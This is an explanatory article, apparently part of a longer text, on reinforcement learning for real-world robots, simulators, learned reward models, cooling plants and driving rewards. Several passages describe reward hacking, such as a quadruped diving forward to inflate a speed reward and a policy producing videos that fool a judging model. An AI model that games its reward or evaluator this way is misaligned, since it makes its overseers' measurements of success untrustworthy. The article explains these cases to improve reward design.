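Ace's simulator has separate physics models for the ball's flight, its contact with the table and its contact with the racket. Each combines equations with a machine-learning model that predicts corrections to them. The team noticed some errors in the equations only when opponents hit harder. On very fast shots, the flight model overestimated air resistance, so real balls dropped later than predicted. Dürr says a smash that lands on the table in simulation flies too far in reality.

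The repairs reinforced one another. Better cameras measured real balls more accurately, which exposed errors in the simulated physics. A robot trained on the corrected physics could keep up with stronger players, whose faster shots gave the team data on speeds and spins it had not measured before.

Besides correcting the simulator, researchers can use domain randomisation, which varies uncertain properties such as friction or lighting between simulated attempts. The policy then has to work across a range that should include the real values. Sony AI did something similar with its later serves, searching for ones that worked with many slightly different tosses of the ball, and far fewer then failed on the real robot.

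### Earlier transfers: a racing drone and a fusion device

In 2023, a drone called Swift beat three human champions on a physical race track, winning 15 of 25 races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, first trained its policy in simulation, with a reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. They then recorded real flights, added the measured errors in sensing and motion to the simulator, and continued training there. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and its fastest race was half a second faster than the best human's. Its reward did not take the opponent into account. Swift flew just as fast when it had a safe lead, and four of its ten losses came from colliding with the other drone. It also could not recover from a crash or cope with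 lighting unlike that in its training. Three years later, Ace applied the method to table tennis, where the opponent affects every shot.

A year before Swift, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used the method to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in place with magnets for fusion research. The reward in Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, measured how closely the plasma matched the position, current and shape that operators had asked for, so it was much closer to the real aim than Ace's reward is. The policy had to command 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, so it was a small network, while the critic was much larger. Simulated runs ended whenever they entered conditions where the simulator was known to be unreliable, which taught the policy to avoid them. In the first test on the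 real device, with no further tuning, the policy kept the plasma's outline within an average of 0.75 centimetres of its target. The goal was 2 centimetres. Later, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, worked on avoiding a disturbance that can disrupt the plasma. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, returned to the Swiss device to learn a model of the plasma and plan safe shutdowns.

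### Simulators learned from video

Balls, drones and plasmas obey equations that engineers can write down. A kitchen has too many objects for that, so some researchers train a world model on recordings of robots and use it as the simulator. Given a camera image and a movement of the arm, the model generates the next image. (Others use such models to plan without any reward.)

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy already trained on human demonstrations. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. For each task, it made eight attempts of up to 40 steps inside the video model. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gave each generated video a reward of 1 if the task looked complete and 0 if not. Training then made the successful attempts more likely. Nobody had to build a virtual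 kitchen or write a reward formula for each task, but both the video model and GPT-4o could be wrong.

The team ran 50 trials per task on a real arm to compare the resulting policy with the original and with one trained in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator of the same robot.

| Task on the real robot | Demonstrations only | Conventional simulator | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
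| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the aubergine in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the aubergine in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The conventional simulator had an advantage over World-Gymnast in this comparison, because only its training included digital copies of the four test set-ups. But the two methods also used different rewards. The original policy completed so few tasks in SIMPLER that it learned almost nothing from a reward of 0 or 1, so Sharma and colleagues had to add rewards for partial progress.

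In another experiment, they trained the policy in the video model from the same images it would face in the test. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at the other tasks.

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot on real hardware and uses a video model to generate extra training data from each attempt. It takes a real sequence of movements, changes it slightly and generates a video of what might have happened instead. A reward model labels each video as a success or a failure. Generated data counts for less while the policy is still uncertain, and its share never exceeds 30%.

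Every task began with 20 human demonstrations, and a person could step in during practice. The comparison method, HIL-SERL, trained on the real robot in the same way but without generated attempts.

| Task | HIL-SERL | WorldSample |
|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster button | 84% in 30 minutes | 95% in 24 minutes |
| Insert a block into a hole | 63% in 60 minutes | 95% in 30 minutes |
| Pick the right object from a plate | 66% in 75 minutes | 95% in 50 minutes |
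| Put an object in a container | 55% in 110 minutes | 84% in 100 minutes |
| Move a ring from one peg to another | 10% in 140 minutes | 42% in 120 minutes |

Average success rose from 56% to 82%. A third method, WMPO, which practised only in the video model, averaged 69% and needed about nine hours of training per task. So generated experience was useful alone, but worked better when combined with real attempts.

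How the program mixed in the generated attempts also mattered. On the block task, removing the rule that holds them back early in training cut success from 95% to 61%, slightly below the method with no generated data. Removing both that rule and the one that balances successes and failures cut it only to 86%, an odd result that suggests single-task figures like these are noisy.

### What is still hard to simulate

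Conventional simulators handle walking robots and rigid objects fairly well. According to Sharma and colleagues, they are weaker at simulating soft objects and the varied look of real surfaces, and people have to model every object and scene by hand. A learned video model avoids most of that work, but it can generate events that could not happen. A policy might then learn to exploit the invented physics, or to produce a video that the judging model wrongly classifies as a success, which would be reward hacking. Sharma and colleagues also found that their model does not work from starting images very different from those it trained on.

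Contact is particularly difficult because a small error in where two objects touch can make a part jam instead of sliding into place. Xue and colleagues found that purely model-based methods came closest to their own method on the toaster button and container tasks, and fell furthest behind on insertion and assembly, where generated videos were a poorer guide.

To simulate contact well, the video model needed recordings of a real robot arm's own attempts, including its failures. Demonstrations alone did little to improve the model, because people who demonstrate a task rarely fumble it. They raised its score on a standard measure of image accuracy from 8.5 decibels, before any training on the task, to only 10.3. With the robot's own attempts, the score rose to 28.4, which means the average squared error was about 65 times smaller than with demonstrations alone.

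## Robots that practise on real hardware

When a robot practises on real hardware, the physics is always right, even when a part jams or a cloth crumples. But each attempt takes time and wears the hardware, and someone has to judge whether the attempt worked and put the objects back for the next one. How much practice a robot needs depends heavily on what it starts with, which can be nothing, a few demonstrations, a policy trained in simulation or a large pre-trained model.

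### Learning to walk from nothing

In 2022, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, without any demonstrations or simulated practice. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, used a robot called the Unitree A1 and a variant of Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm that later trained Ace. The policy chose target angles for the robot's 12 joints 20 times a second. The reward at each step was

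r = rᵥ − 0.1ω²

where ω is how fast the robot turns left or right, and rᵥ depends on its forward speed. At any speed between the target and twice the target, rᵥ is 1. Below the target it falls in a straight line, to 0.5 for standing still and 0 for walking backwards at the target speed. The robot can therefore tell a slightly better movement from a slightly worse one at every step, long before it can walk.

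At first the robot mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily, and after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance. By 15 minutes it had settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright. All four runs on flat ground needed fewer than 20,000 actions, or about 17 minutes of experience. The robot also learned to walk on a memory-foam mattress, on bark mulch about a foot deep, on a lawn and on a hiking trail, with a separate training run for each. Another team had trained the same model of robot in simulation with 1.2 billion actions, equivalent to four and a half months of experience, though the resulting policy could handle many kinds of ground.

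An early version of the reward measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing. A robot that pitches onto its head moves quickly in that direction, so the robot learned to dive forwards, which is an example of reward hacking. The team fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead.

Much of the efficiency came from extra computation, as it did for BBF on Atari. After every action, a laptop updated the critic 20 times and the policy once. So many updates can make a critic overfit. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that several standard ways of preventing this worked about equally well.

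The robot still needed a good deal of human help. The designers kept each joint within a limited range around a normal standing pose, and in simulation the agent made no progress without this limit. When the robot tipped more than 30 degrees, a policy from an earlier project got it back on its feet. People lifted the robot when it was about to leave the training area. The software detected that no foot was touching the ground and gave a reward of 0 until they put it down.

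Two months earlier, *DayDreamer* (2022) had shown that the same model of robot could learn to walk in about an hour and 72,000 actions. It used Dreamer, the forerunner of the Atari agent DreamerV3, which learns a world model and practises much of the time inside that model. The DayDreamer robot had no ready-made policy for getting up, so its hour is not directly comparable with the 20 minutes. With the same settings, Dreamer also learned to control three other robots, including a wheeled one that navigated to a goal using only camera images.

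These results are now mainly of historical interest. The 2022 experiments showed that legged robots did not need the simulated training, demonstrations or ready-made movement patterns that several earlier papers had argued were necessary.

### Why handling objects is harder

A walking robot can compute its own reward from sensors in its body that measure its speed and tilt, but no sensor measures how well a shirt is folded. A walking robot gets a slightly higher reward as soon as it does slightly better, whereas an arm that almost grasps a cup may get nothing. Handling objects resembles the cleaning robot's 20 junctions in this way, because that robot got a reward only if it made every turn correctly. A walking robot can also learn to stand up after a fall, but a cup that falls off the table stays on the floor until someone picks it up.

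In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) observe that the fast successes on real hardware came largely from tasks where the robot can easily tell what is going on, such as walking or moving an arm with a camera above its workspace.

They chose a task without this advantage, in which a small humanoid robot called NAO dribbles a ball into a goal. The ball often leaves the cameras' view as the robot approaches it. The robot started with 50 expert demonstrations, and existing software controlled its legs, so the policy only had to choose how fast to move forwards, move sideways and turn.

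A hand-written formula rewarded the robot for approaching the ball, facing it and moving it towards the goal, with a bonus of 10 for scoring and a penalty for losing sight of the ball. The rewards for progress applied only while the cameras were tracking the ball continuously, because an error in its estimated position could otherwise have been counted as progress. The scoring bonus was still sometimes given for goals that had not happened, so the researchers counted the real ones separately.

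Each version of the agent could take 7,000 actions on the robot. One that only imitated the demonstrations never scored, and neither did one that learned from practice but had no memory of where the ball had been. A version with a general-purpose memory scored four goals. A version with a world model that predicted the ball's position while it was out of sight scored nine, the first after ten minutes. In a later test, it scored from all five ball positions, two of them new. These are small numbers from single training sessions, but a larger test in simulation also found that both versions with memory did far better than the two without.

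### A few demonstrations and a person at the controls

Demonstrations help with sparse rewards because they contain successes from the start. A robot arm that moved at random might never plug in a cable, but a person can steer it through the task several times before it begins to practise. SERL, a software package released in 2024, combined demonstrations with efficient learning on a real arm. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, added a person who watches the robot practise and takes over when it is about to go wrong. ("HIL" stands for "human in the loop".)

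HIL-SERL gets its reward from an image classifier, which people train on examples of success and failure before practice begins. The robot receives a reward when the classifier detects a success. Nobody has to write a formula for "the cable is plugged in", but if the classifier makes a mistake, the robot can learn to repeat whatever caused it.

HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success on its original tasks after one to two and a half hours of practice on each. Other teams have had less success with it. In the WorldSample experiments, it succeeded 56% of the time on average. *VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.8% across nine chemistry laboratory tasks, such as moving small vials between racks and fitting a tip to a pipette.

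The laboratory tasks are harder because some allow an error of only a quarter of a millimetre, and in most of them the objects can start anywhere in an area up to 40 centimetres across. HIL-SERL trains a compact network for one task, so it had little prior learning to help it handle the varied starting positions. In the vial task, the operator was still making 92% of the movements at the end of training. In a task where two arms cleaned a test tube with a brush, the operator corrected 19,196 steps, or about 21 minutes of steering at the system's nominal 15 steps a second, and the robot never managed the task alone.

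The same description can therefore cover very different amounts of human work. If the robot improves quickly, the person steps in less and less and can eventually leave it alone, but otherwise the person ends up doing the task.

### Starting in simulation and continuing on the robot

A robot trained in a simulator can keep learning on real hardware, although Ace's policy stopped learning when it moved to the real table. Yarden As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* that the obvious method, loading the simulator-trained networks and continuing with the same algorithm, can destroy the skill the robot learned in simulation.

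The experiments included more than 100 training runs on three robots: an arm that grasps and lifts a cube, a quadruped that follows joystick commands, and a remote-controlled car that parks at a given spot. All three did well in simulation and worse in reality. The arm found the cube but often failed to lift it, because the simulator did not model the contact between gripper and cube accurately. The car overshot its parking spot because its tyres did not slide as they had in simulation.

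The robot loses the skill in what the researchers call a "downward spiral". The critic learned its ratings in simulation, so it overrates some actions on the real robot. Training moves the policy towards those actions, which take the robot into situations where the critic is even less reliable. Training on the new data then makes both the critic and the policy worse.

The main remedy is to let the critic adapt before the policy follows it. For small errors, the analysis gives a limit on how far a wrong critic can distort one policy update:

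distortion ≤ β · c · qᴹ · e

Here e is the critic's current error, and q is the fraction of it that remains after one critic update. M is the number of critic updates before each policy update, β is the policy's learning rate (step size), and c measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the policy. If q is 0.9, 20 critic updates leave only 12% of the error. The researchers therefore updated the policy once for every 20 critic updates and gave it a very small learning rate. When they updated both networks equally often, with the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved.

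It also helps to keep old data. At first, half of each training batch can come from the simulator or earlier experiments, and this share then falls to zero. If the old data is no longer available, the robot can run its original policy for a while and record the results before it starts learning. The quadruped and the car needed this preparation, but the arm learned well without it.

With these changes, the arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of practice, including resets. The car parked faster and more accurately after 20 attempts. The quadruped's result is weaker evidence of what walking robots need, because its designers deliberately limited its training in simulation to a third of the usual range of forward speeds. They did this because a policy trained on the full range already worked well on the real robot. Walking robots therefore often have less to gain from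 real practice than arms do.

People built the simulators and wrote the rewards. The car's reward included the term dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, the distance to the goal one step ago minus the distance now. This term is negative when the car moves away from the goal, so rolling back and forth earns nothing. People also put the robots back after each attempt and monitored their safety.

### Practising from a large pre-trained model: π∗0.6

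In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a method for improving a robot model that can already do many tasks. The model, π∗0.6, is a vision-language-action model like the one World-Gymnast started from. It uses images from three cameras and sends 50 commands a second to two arms with simple grippers. Before practising, it learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, on many tasks and several kinds of robot.

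Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call the method RECAP. People first give the model extra demonstrations of the task it is going to practise. It then goes through the following cycle one or more times:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. The program converts each label into rewards. Every step costs 1, the final step of a success gives 0, and the final step of a failure gives a large penalty.
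3. A value function learns from these rewards. When an attempt is heading for success, its estimate is the number of steps left, with a minus sign.
4. The program uses the value function to label every action in the data as "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it helped more than expected.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot next attempts the task, it always receives the label "positive".

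Without the large penalty in step 2, a robot that dropped the coffee after 100 steps would score −100, which is better than the −500 of a robot that served it after 500 steps.

The labels in step 4 depend on the advantage, which compares what happened with what the value function predicted:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now)

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 600 steps to fold, so V is −600. Fifty steps later, the robot has straightened a sleeve and V is −500. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, so the robot has saved 50 steps, or one second. If it had crumpled the sleeve and V had fallen to −620, the advantage would have been −70. An action gets the label "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the team sets separately for each task. Actions by a human operator always get this label, because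 the team assumes that experts make good corrections.

A single label at the end of an attempt can produce thousands of labels for individual actions. A robot may fold a sleeve well during an attempt that fails, or lose ten seconds to a clumsy grab during one that succeeds.

Step 5 works by separating good actions from common ones. Suppose the data contains 100 attempts to pick up a cup. In 80 the robot used grip A, with 20 positive labels, and in 20 it used grip B, with 15 positive labels. A policy that imitated everything would use B 20% of the time. One that imitated only the positive examples would use B in 15 cases out of 35, or 43%. The method can also exaggerate this difference when it chooses actions:

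new probability ∝ p(a) × [p(a | positive) / p(a)]^β

Here p(a) is the probability of action a in all the data, and p(a | positive) is its probability among the positive examples. The usual setting, β = 1, gives the 43%. Setting β to 2 would raise it to 69%, but Amin and colleagues warn that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The main baseline had the same pre-training and the same demonstrations of each task, but no practice. Success meant finishing within a time limit, and human raters judged the quality of the result.

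| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour | Above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 500 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures | Below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures | Above 90% |
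| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | Twice as many successes per hour | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

The final model also beat a version trained only by imitation. In longer runs, it made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. It also assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

The T-shirt result is the best evidence that the reward itself helped. In the other tasks, the operators' corrections could explain part of the improvement, since each one is a new demonstration. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts. In another test without corrections, the team started each attempt with a T-shirt in a position that usually led to a mistake, and counted it as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the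 model succeeded 97% of the time.

The team also tried two established reinforcement learning methods, AWR and PPO, on the T-shirt data. Both struggled to improve on the model that had not practised. The model trained with AWR folded fairly reliably but slowly.

The box task took much more practice. Each round included 600 attempts without help and 360 with an operator ready to step in, for a total of 1,920 over two rounds. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and rose only after the second. If every attempt had used its full ten minutes, the practice would have taken 320 hours of robot time, whereas AlphaZero played 1,920 games of chess in about a second and a half.

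So few attempts were enough because the model was pre-trained. The reward is sparse, and π∗0.6 explores very little, mostly through small random variations in what it already does. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to exploration relies on the model already acting reasonably. Besides giving demonstrations, people had to label the attempts, make the corrections and reset the scene.

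### Faster practice in 2026

Several later methods aim to need less practice. Su and colleagues estimate that π∗0.6 needs more than 1,000 attempts per task, and that RL Token, from a team that includes some of the same researchers, needs 400 to 1,000. RL Token leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small policy beside it, which makes the robot up to three times as productive on the critical part of a task. Another method, RL-100, needs about 12 hours of robot time per task.

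Su and colleagues needed an average of 46 minutes per task with their own method, VLA-Precision. It starts with π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, and 60 to 120 demonstrations of the task. The robot then practises while an operator corrects it and training continues in the background.

The method gets more out of each correction than HIL-SERL does. When an operator takes over, the program records both the operator's action and the one the robot was about to take, then trains the critic to rate the operator's action higher. If the critic were trained only on the attempt's success, it would not learn that the robot's own action might have ruined the attempt.

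The policy is also compared with a fixed copy of itself from before practice, and a new action counts as an improvement only if all of several critics rate it higher than the copy's action. This guards against the kind of spiral that Yarden As and colleagues described, in which a policy pursues an overrated action. When Su and colleagues instead trained the policy to maximise the critic's rating directly, average success on four tasks fell from 96% to 9%.

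VLA-Precision succeeded in 177 of 180 attempts across the nine laboratory tasks. The table compares it with three earlier methods whose developers had reported excellent results on other tasks.

| Method | Results on its developers' own tasks | Success on the nine laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Near-perfect after 1–2.5 hours | 2.8% |
| ConRFT | 96.3% after 45–90 minutes | 7.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 95.2% after 150 attempts | 10.0% |
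| π0.5, demonstrations only | – | 67.8% |
| VLA-Precision | – | 98.3% after 46 minutes |

Success rates from different papers can't be compared directly. A method that scores 95% on one set of tasks may score 10% on another, particularly when a rival team chooses the tasks and runs the test.

The table also shows how much a good starting model helps. π0.5 reached 67.8% without any practice, although it had 120 to 200 demonstrations per task, more than VLA-Precision had. HIL-SERL starts with a small network, while ConRFT and Robo-Dopamine use an older pre-trained model called Octo, so most of VLA-Precision's lead over these three could come from starting with π0.5. Practice added about 30 percentage points and helped most on the hardest tasks, raising success at tube brushing from 10% to 95%.

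On five of the tasks, the operators still corrected an average of about 2,500 steps per task, or just under three minutes of steering.

### Replacing the human judge

Labelling 1,000 attempts at folding laundry by hand is tedious, and one label per attempt gives the robot little to learn from if it nearly always fails. Researchers are therefore training models to estimate a robot's progress through a task from camera images. Such a model can provide a shaped reward for any task visible on camera, without a hand-written formula.

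These models can also make mistakes that the robot learns to exploit. For example, a model can mistake a crumpled shirt in the right place for a folded one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *RARM* by withholding the reward whenever the model's output is uncertain.

RARM needs one video of a successful attempt at the task. It cuts the video into overlapping clips of five frames and gives each clip a progress value between 0 and 1, based on when it occurs. As the robot practises, RARM compares the latest five frames of the attempt with every clip to find the best match. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and the matching clip's progress value is higher than any the robot has reached so far in that attempt. Otherwise it gets 0.

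Suppose the robot has reached 0.40. If its next movement strongly matches the clip at 0.46, it earns 1. If it then drops the cloth in a heap that looks vaguely like the clip at 0.80, it earns nothing because the match is too weak. It also earns nothing for returning to 0.44, so it can't collect rewards by repeating a step.

The part of RARM that compares clips was trained on ordinary videos, with no data from robots. It learned to give high scores to clips from the same part of a video and low scores to clips from elsewhere. It also learned to give low scores to clips played backwards, which teaches it to distinguish folding from unfolding.

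Yang and colleagues tested RARM on a two-armed robot controlled by π0, another model from Physical Intelligence. The robot practised each task 90 times with one of three rewards: one for success only, one from an earlier progress model called RoboMeter, or RARM's. The table shows successes out of 30 test attempts.

| Task | No practice | Success only | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
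| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between the arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes in three stages | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM helped most with folding, where the robot almost never completed all three stages by chance and so rarely received a reward for success. Even with RARM, it folded successfully only four times out of 30 after its first 30 practice attempts. On the passing task, the robot learned less from RoboMeter's detailed but unreliable rewards than from a plain record of success and failure.

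RARM can also reward false progress. In one comparison, it gave a failed attempt at folding half as much reward as a successful one, while four other progress models gave the failed attempt between 82% and 97% as much. Without its rule about weak matches, RARM gave the failed attempt almost twice the reward of the successful one.

Yang and colleagues say that RARM may struggle to judge from camera images how firm a grip is or how hard two parts press together. It can also mistake which stage a task has reached when the same movement repeats, as in stirring, because similar images occur at several stages. The reward requires only one human demonstration, but the robot in these tests still depended on a model that had learned from many other demonstrations.

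### The reset problem

Judging a robot's attempts more accurately doesn't remove the need to reset its surroundings between them. A simulator can return to its starting state instantly, but a real robot's surroundings stay as the last attempt left them. Each time NAO tried to score a goal, an operator had to put the robot and the ball back in position, and the robot learned nothing in the meantime. The arm, quadruped and car that continued learning after simulation also needed manual resets, as did π∗0.6.

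Walking robots have come closest to learning without resets. A quadruped earlier and simpler than the A1 learned to walk in two hours with people resetting it by hand. The A1 then used a learned policy to get up, and Dreamer trained with no resets. But a robot that walks well soon reaches the edge of its training area, so Smith and colleagues had to keep carrying theirs back.

Robot arms can learn tasks in pairs, so that closing a drawer resets the task of opening it. Amin and colleagues suggest that a vision-language-action model could determine on its own how to restore the scene. Corrections also reduce the number of resets, because an operator who catches a cup before it falls doesn't have to clean up afterwards. But some tasks use up materials. A robot can unfold a shirt and start again, but it needs fresh coffee to make another espresso and a new sheet of cardboard to make another box.

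## Writing the reward for cooling plants, cars and hospital patients

A cooling plant runs day and night, so it doesn't need resetting between attempts, and its electricity meters can supply a reward every few minutes. But saving electricity can't be the only aim, since a plant could use none by letting the building overheat. A driving program has to balance progress against safety, and a doctor may have to choose between raising a patient's blood pressure now and protecting their organs later. In each case, someone has to combine the aims into a single reward.

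The usual method is a weighted sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x measures one thing, such as distance driven or damage done, and the weights set how much each counts relative to the others. If each metre driven adds 1 point and a crash subtracts 100, 100 metres of driving offset a crash. Designers can also turn some aims into limits, or reward only a final outcome, such as a patient's survival.

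### Cooling two sites with one reward and 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at two cooling plants, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a provider of building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

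Every five minutes, the agent, called BCOOLER, chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. The other requirements were set as limits, 59 on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. The team had considered penalties for breaking the limits on readings, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be.

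A program can guarantee that it never chooses a forbidden setting, but it has to predict what a sensor will read. BCOOLER therefore made each decision in four steps:

1. It listed up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the power use for each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest reading of each limited sensor.
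3. It discarded combinations likely to break a limit, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
4. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted power use, again counting disagreement as a cost. In 5% of decisions it explored instead, and disagreement then counted in a combination's favour.

Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C). If the networks' predictions average 44.5°F, with a standard deviation of 0.8, BCOOLER adds the two, gets 45.3 and discards the combination. Now suppose two combinations remain. The predictions average 500 kilowatts for A, with a standard deviation of 10, and 490 for B, with a standard deviation of 30. BCOOLER normally adds the standard deviation here too, so it would choose A (510 against 520). When exploring, it subtracts the standard deviation instead, so it chooses B (460 against 490) and the networks can learn more about it.

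### Learning from 300 readings a day

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant. A live plant produces only about 300 examples a day, and the building managers expected BCOOLER to match the existing controller within a few weeks. The team retrained the networks every day on the latest results.

Records from the existing controller were of limited use because it followed fixed rules and hardly ever changed many of its settings. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather rather than from the settings. Their predictions fitted the records well but were useless for choosing settings. Luo and colleagues detected this by testing the networks on facts that engineers already knew, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They then cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50, and finally stopped training on the old controller's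 data, although they had about ten times as much of it as data from BCOOLER.

The limits also took a lot of work, because building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list them all in advance. The limit on one temperature depended on six other quantities. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted settings, and sometimes they ruled out things the old controller did routinely. Whenever BCOOLER found no permitted action or broke a limit too badly, the old controller took over until a person switched BCOOLER back on. Hand-written rules also set the number of chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

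Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the old controller running the plant on alternate days. The team compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the old controller. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the saving might be larger compared with an ordinary plant. But BCOOLER saved less when it was hot and demand was high, and neither trial covered a whole year.

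Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder. The towers used more power, but they sent colder water to the chillers, which reduced total power use. BCOOLER also learned to correct for inaccurate sensors. When a chiller's thermometer read 2°F too high, BCOOLER set that chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F.

There is little public evidence of wider use since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two trials as field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". It doesn't count the cooling of Google's own data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller there may use only predictive control. But Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in those data centres. The two methods overlap in BCOOLER, which predicts 15 minutes ahead and searches for the best settings, much as a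 predictive controller does, but also learns its predictions from experience and explores to improve them.

### The price of a crash

Driving has no single measure as convenient as energy use. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that had used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the rewards in detail. They had to write to the researchers for missing information because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward and task.

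One of Knox and colleagues' tests compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, so it should get the higher total reward. The researchers could calculate both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. The table shows five of the nine.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
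|---|---|---|---|
| City streets in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City streets, with a different reward (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Left turn at a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The totals depend on assumptions about speed and distance, and the rows use different scales. Only the last reward in the table gives the parked car a higher total than the crash.

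The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress. It deducts 2 points for veering fully into the other lane but only 0.00002 points for completely wrecking the car, the equivalent of 0.02 millimetres of driving. The crash also ends the trip, so the car misses the remaining 500 points, as it would if it stayed parked.

Raising the penalty for crashing helps only if the penalty becomes very large. At 1 point per metre, a car that crashes every 10 kilometres earns 10,000 points between crashes. A parked car earns nothing, so it scores higher only if the penalty for each crash is more than 10,000 points. With a penalty of 100, even a car that crashes every 101 metres scores higher than a parked one.

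The same reasoning shows how much risk a reward accepts. For the left turn, let p be the share of successful attempts at which driving and staying parked score equally:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

This gives a p of 0.835, so driving earns more reward than not driving as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. With the other reward that passed the first test, the limit is about one collision per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. None of the nine rewards set a stricter limit, though one was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

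Their figures imply that a drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres between collisions and a sober one about 75,000. If the reward is 1 point per metre, the crash penalty would have to be about 75 million points to require the sober teenager's level of safety.

Designers have a reason to set low crash penalties. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty is very high, it may correctly learn never to move, and so never get the practice it needs to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves, since a penalty that stayed small would define a different task.

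### Rewarding good habits

Thirteen of the 19 papers also used shaped rewards that encouraged what looked like good driving habits. Some rewarded the car for overtaking or steering straight, and others penalised it for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. Such habits usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the reward encouraged the car to stick to the middle of the track, so it missed the fastest line through the bends.

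All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the reward's weights and tried again. This can catch obvious reward hacking, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. But it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and a longer run or a better algorithm may expose flaws that the designers never saw.

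Even measuring progress is difficult. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

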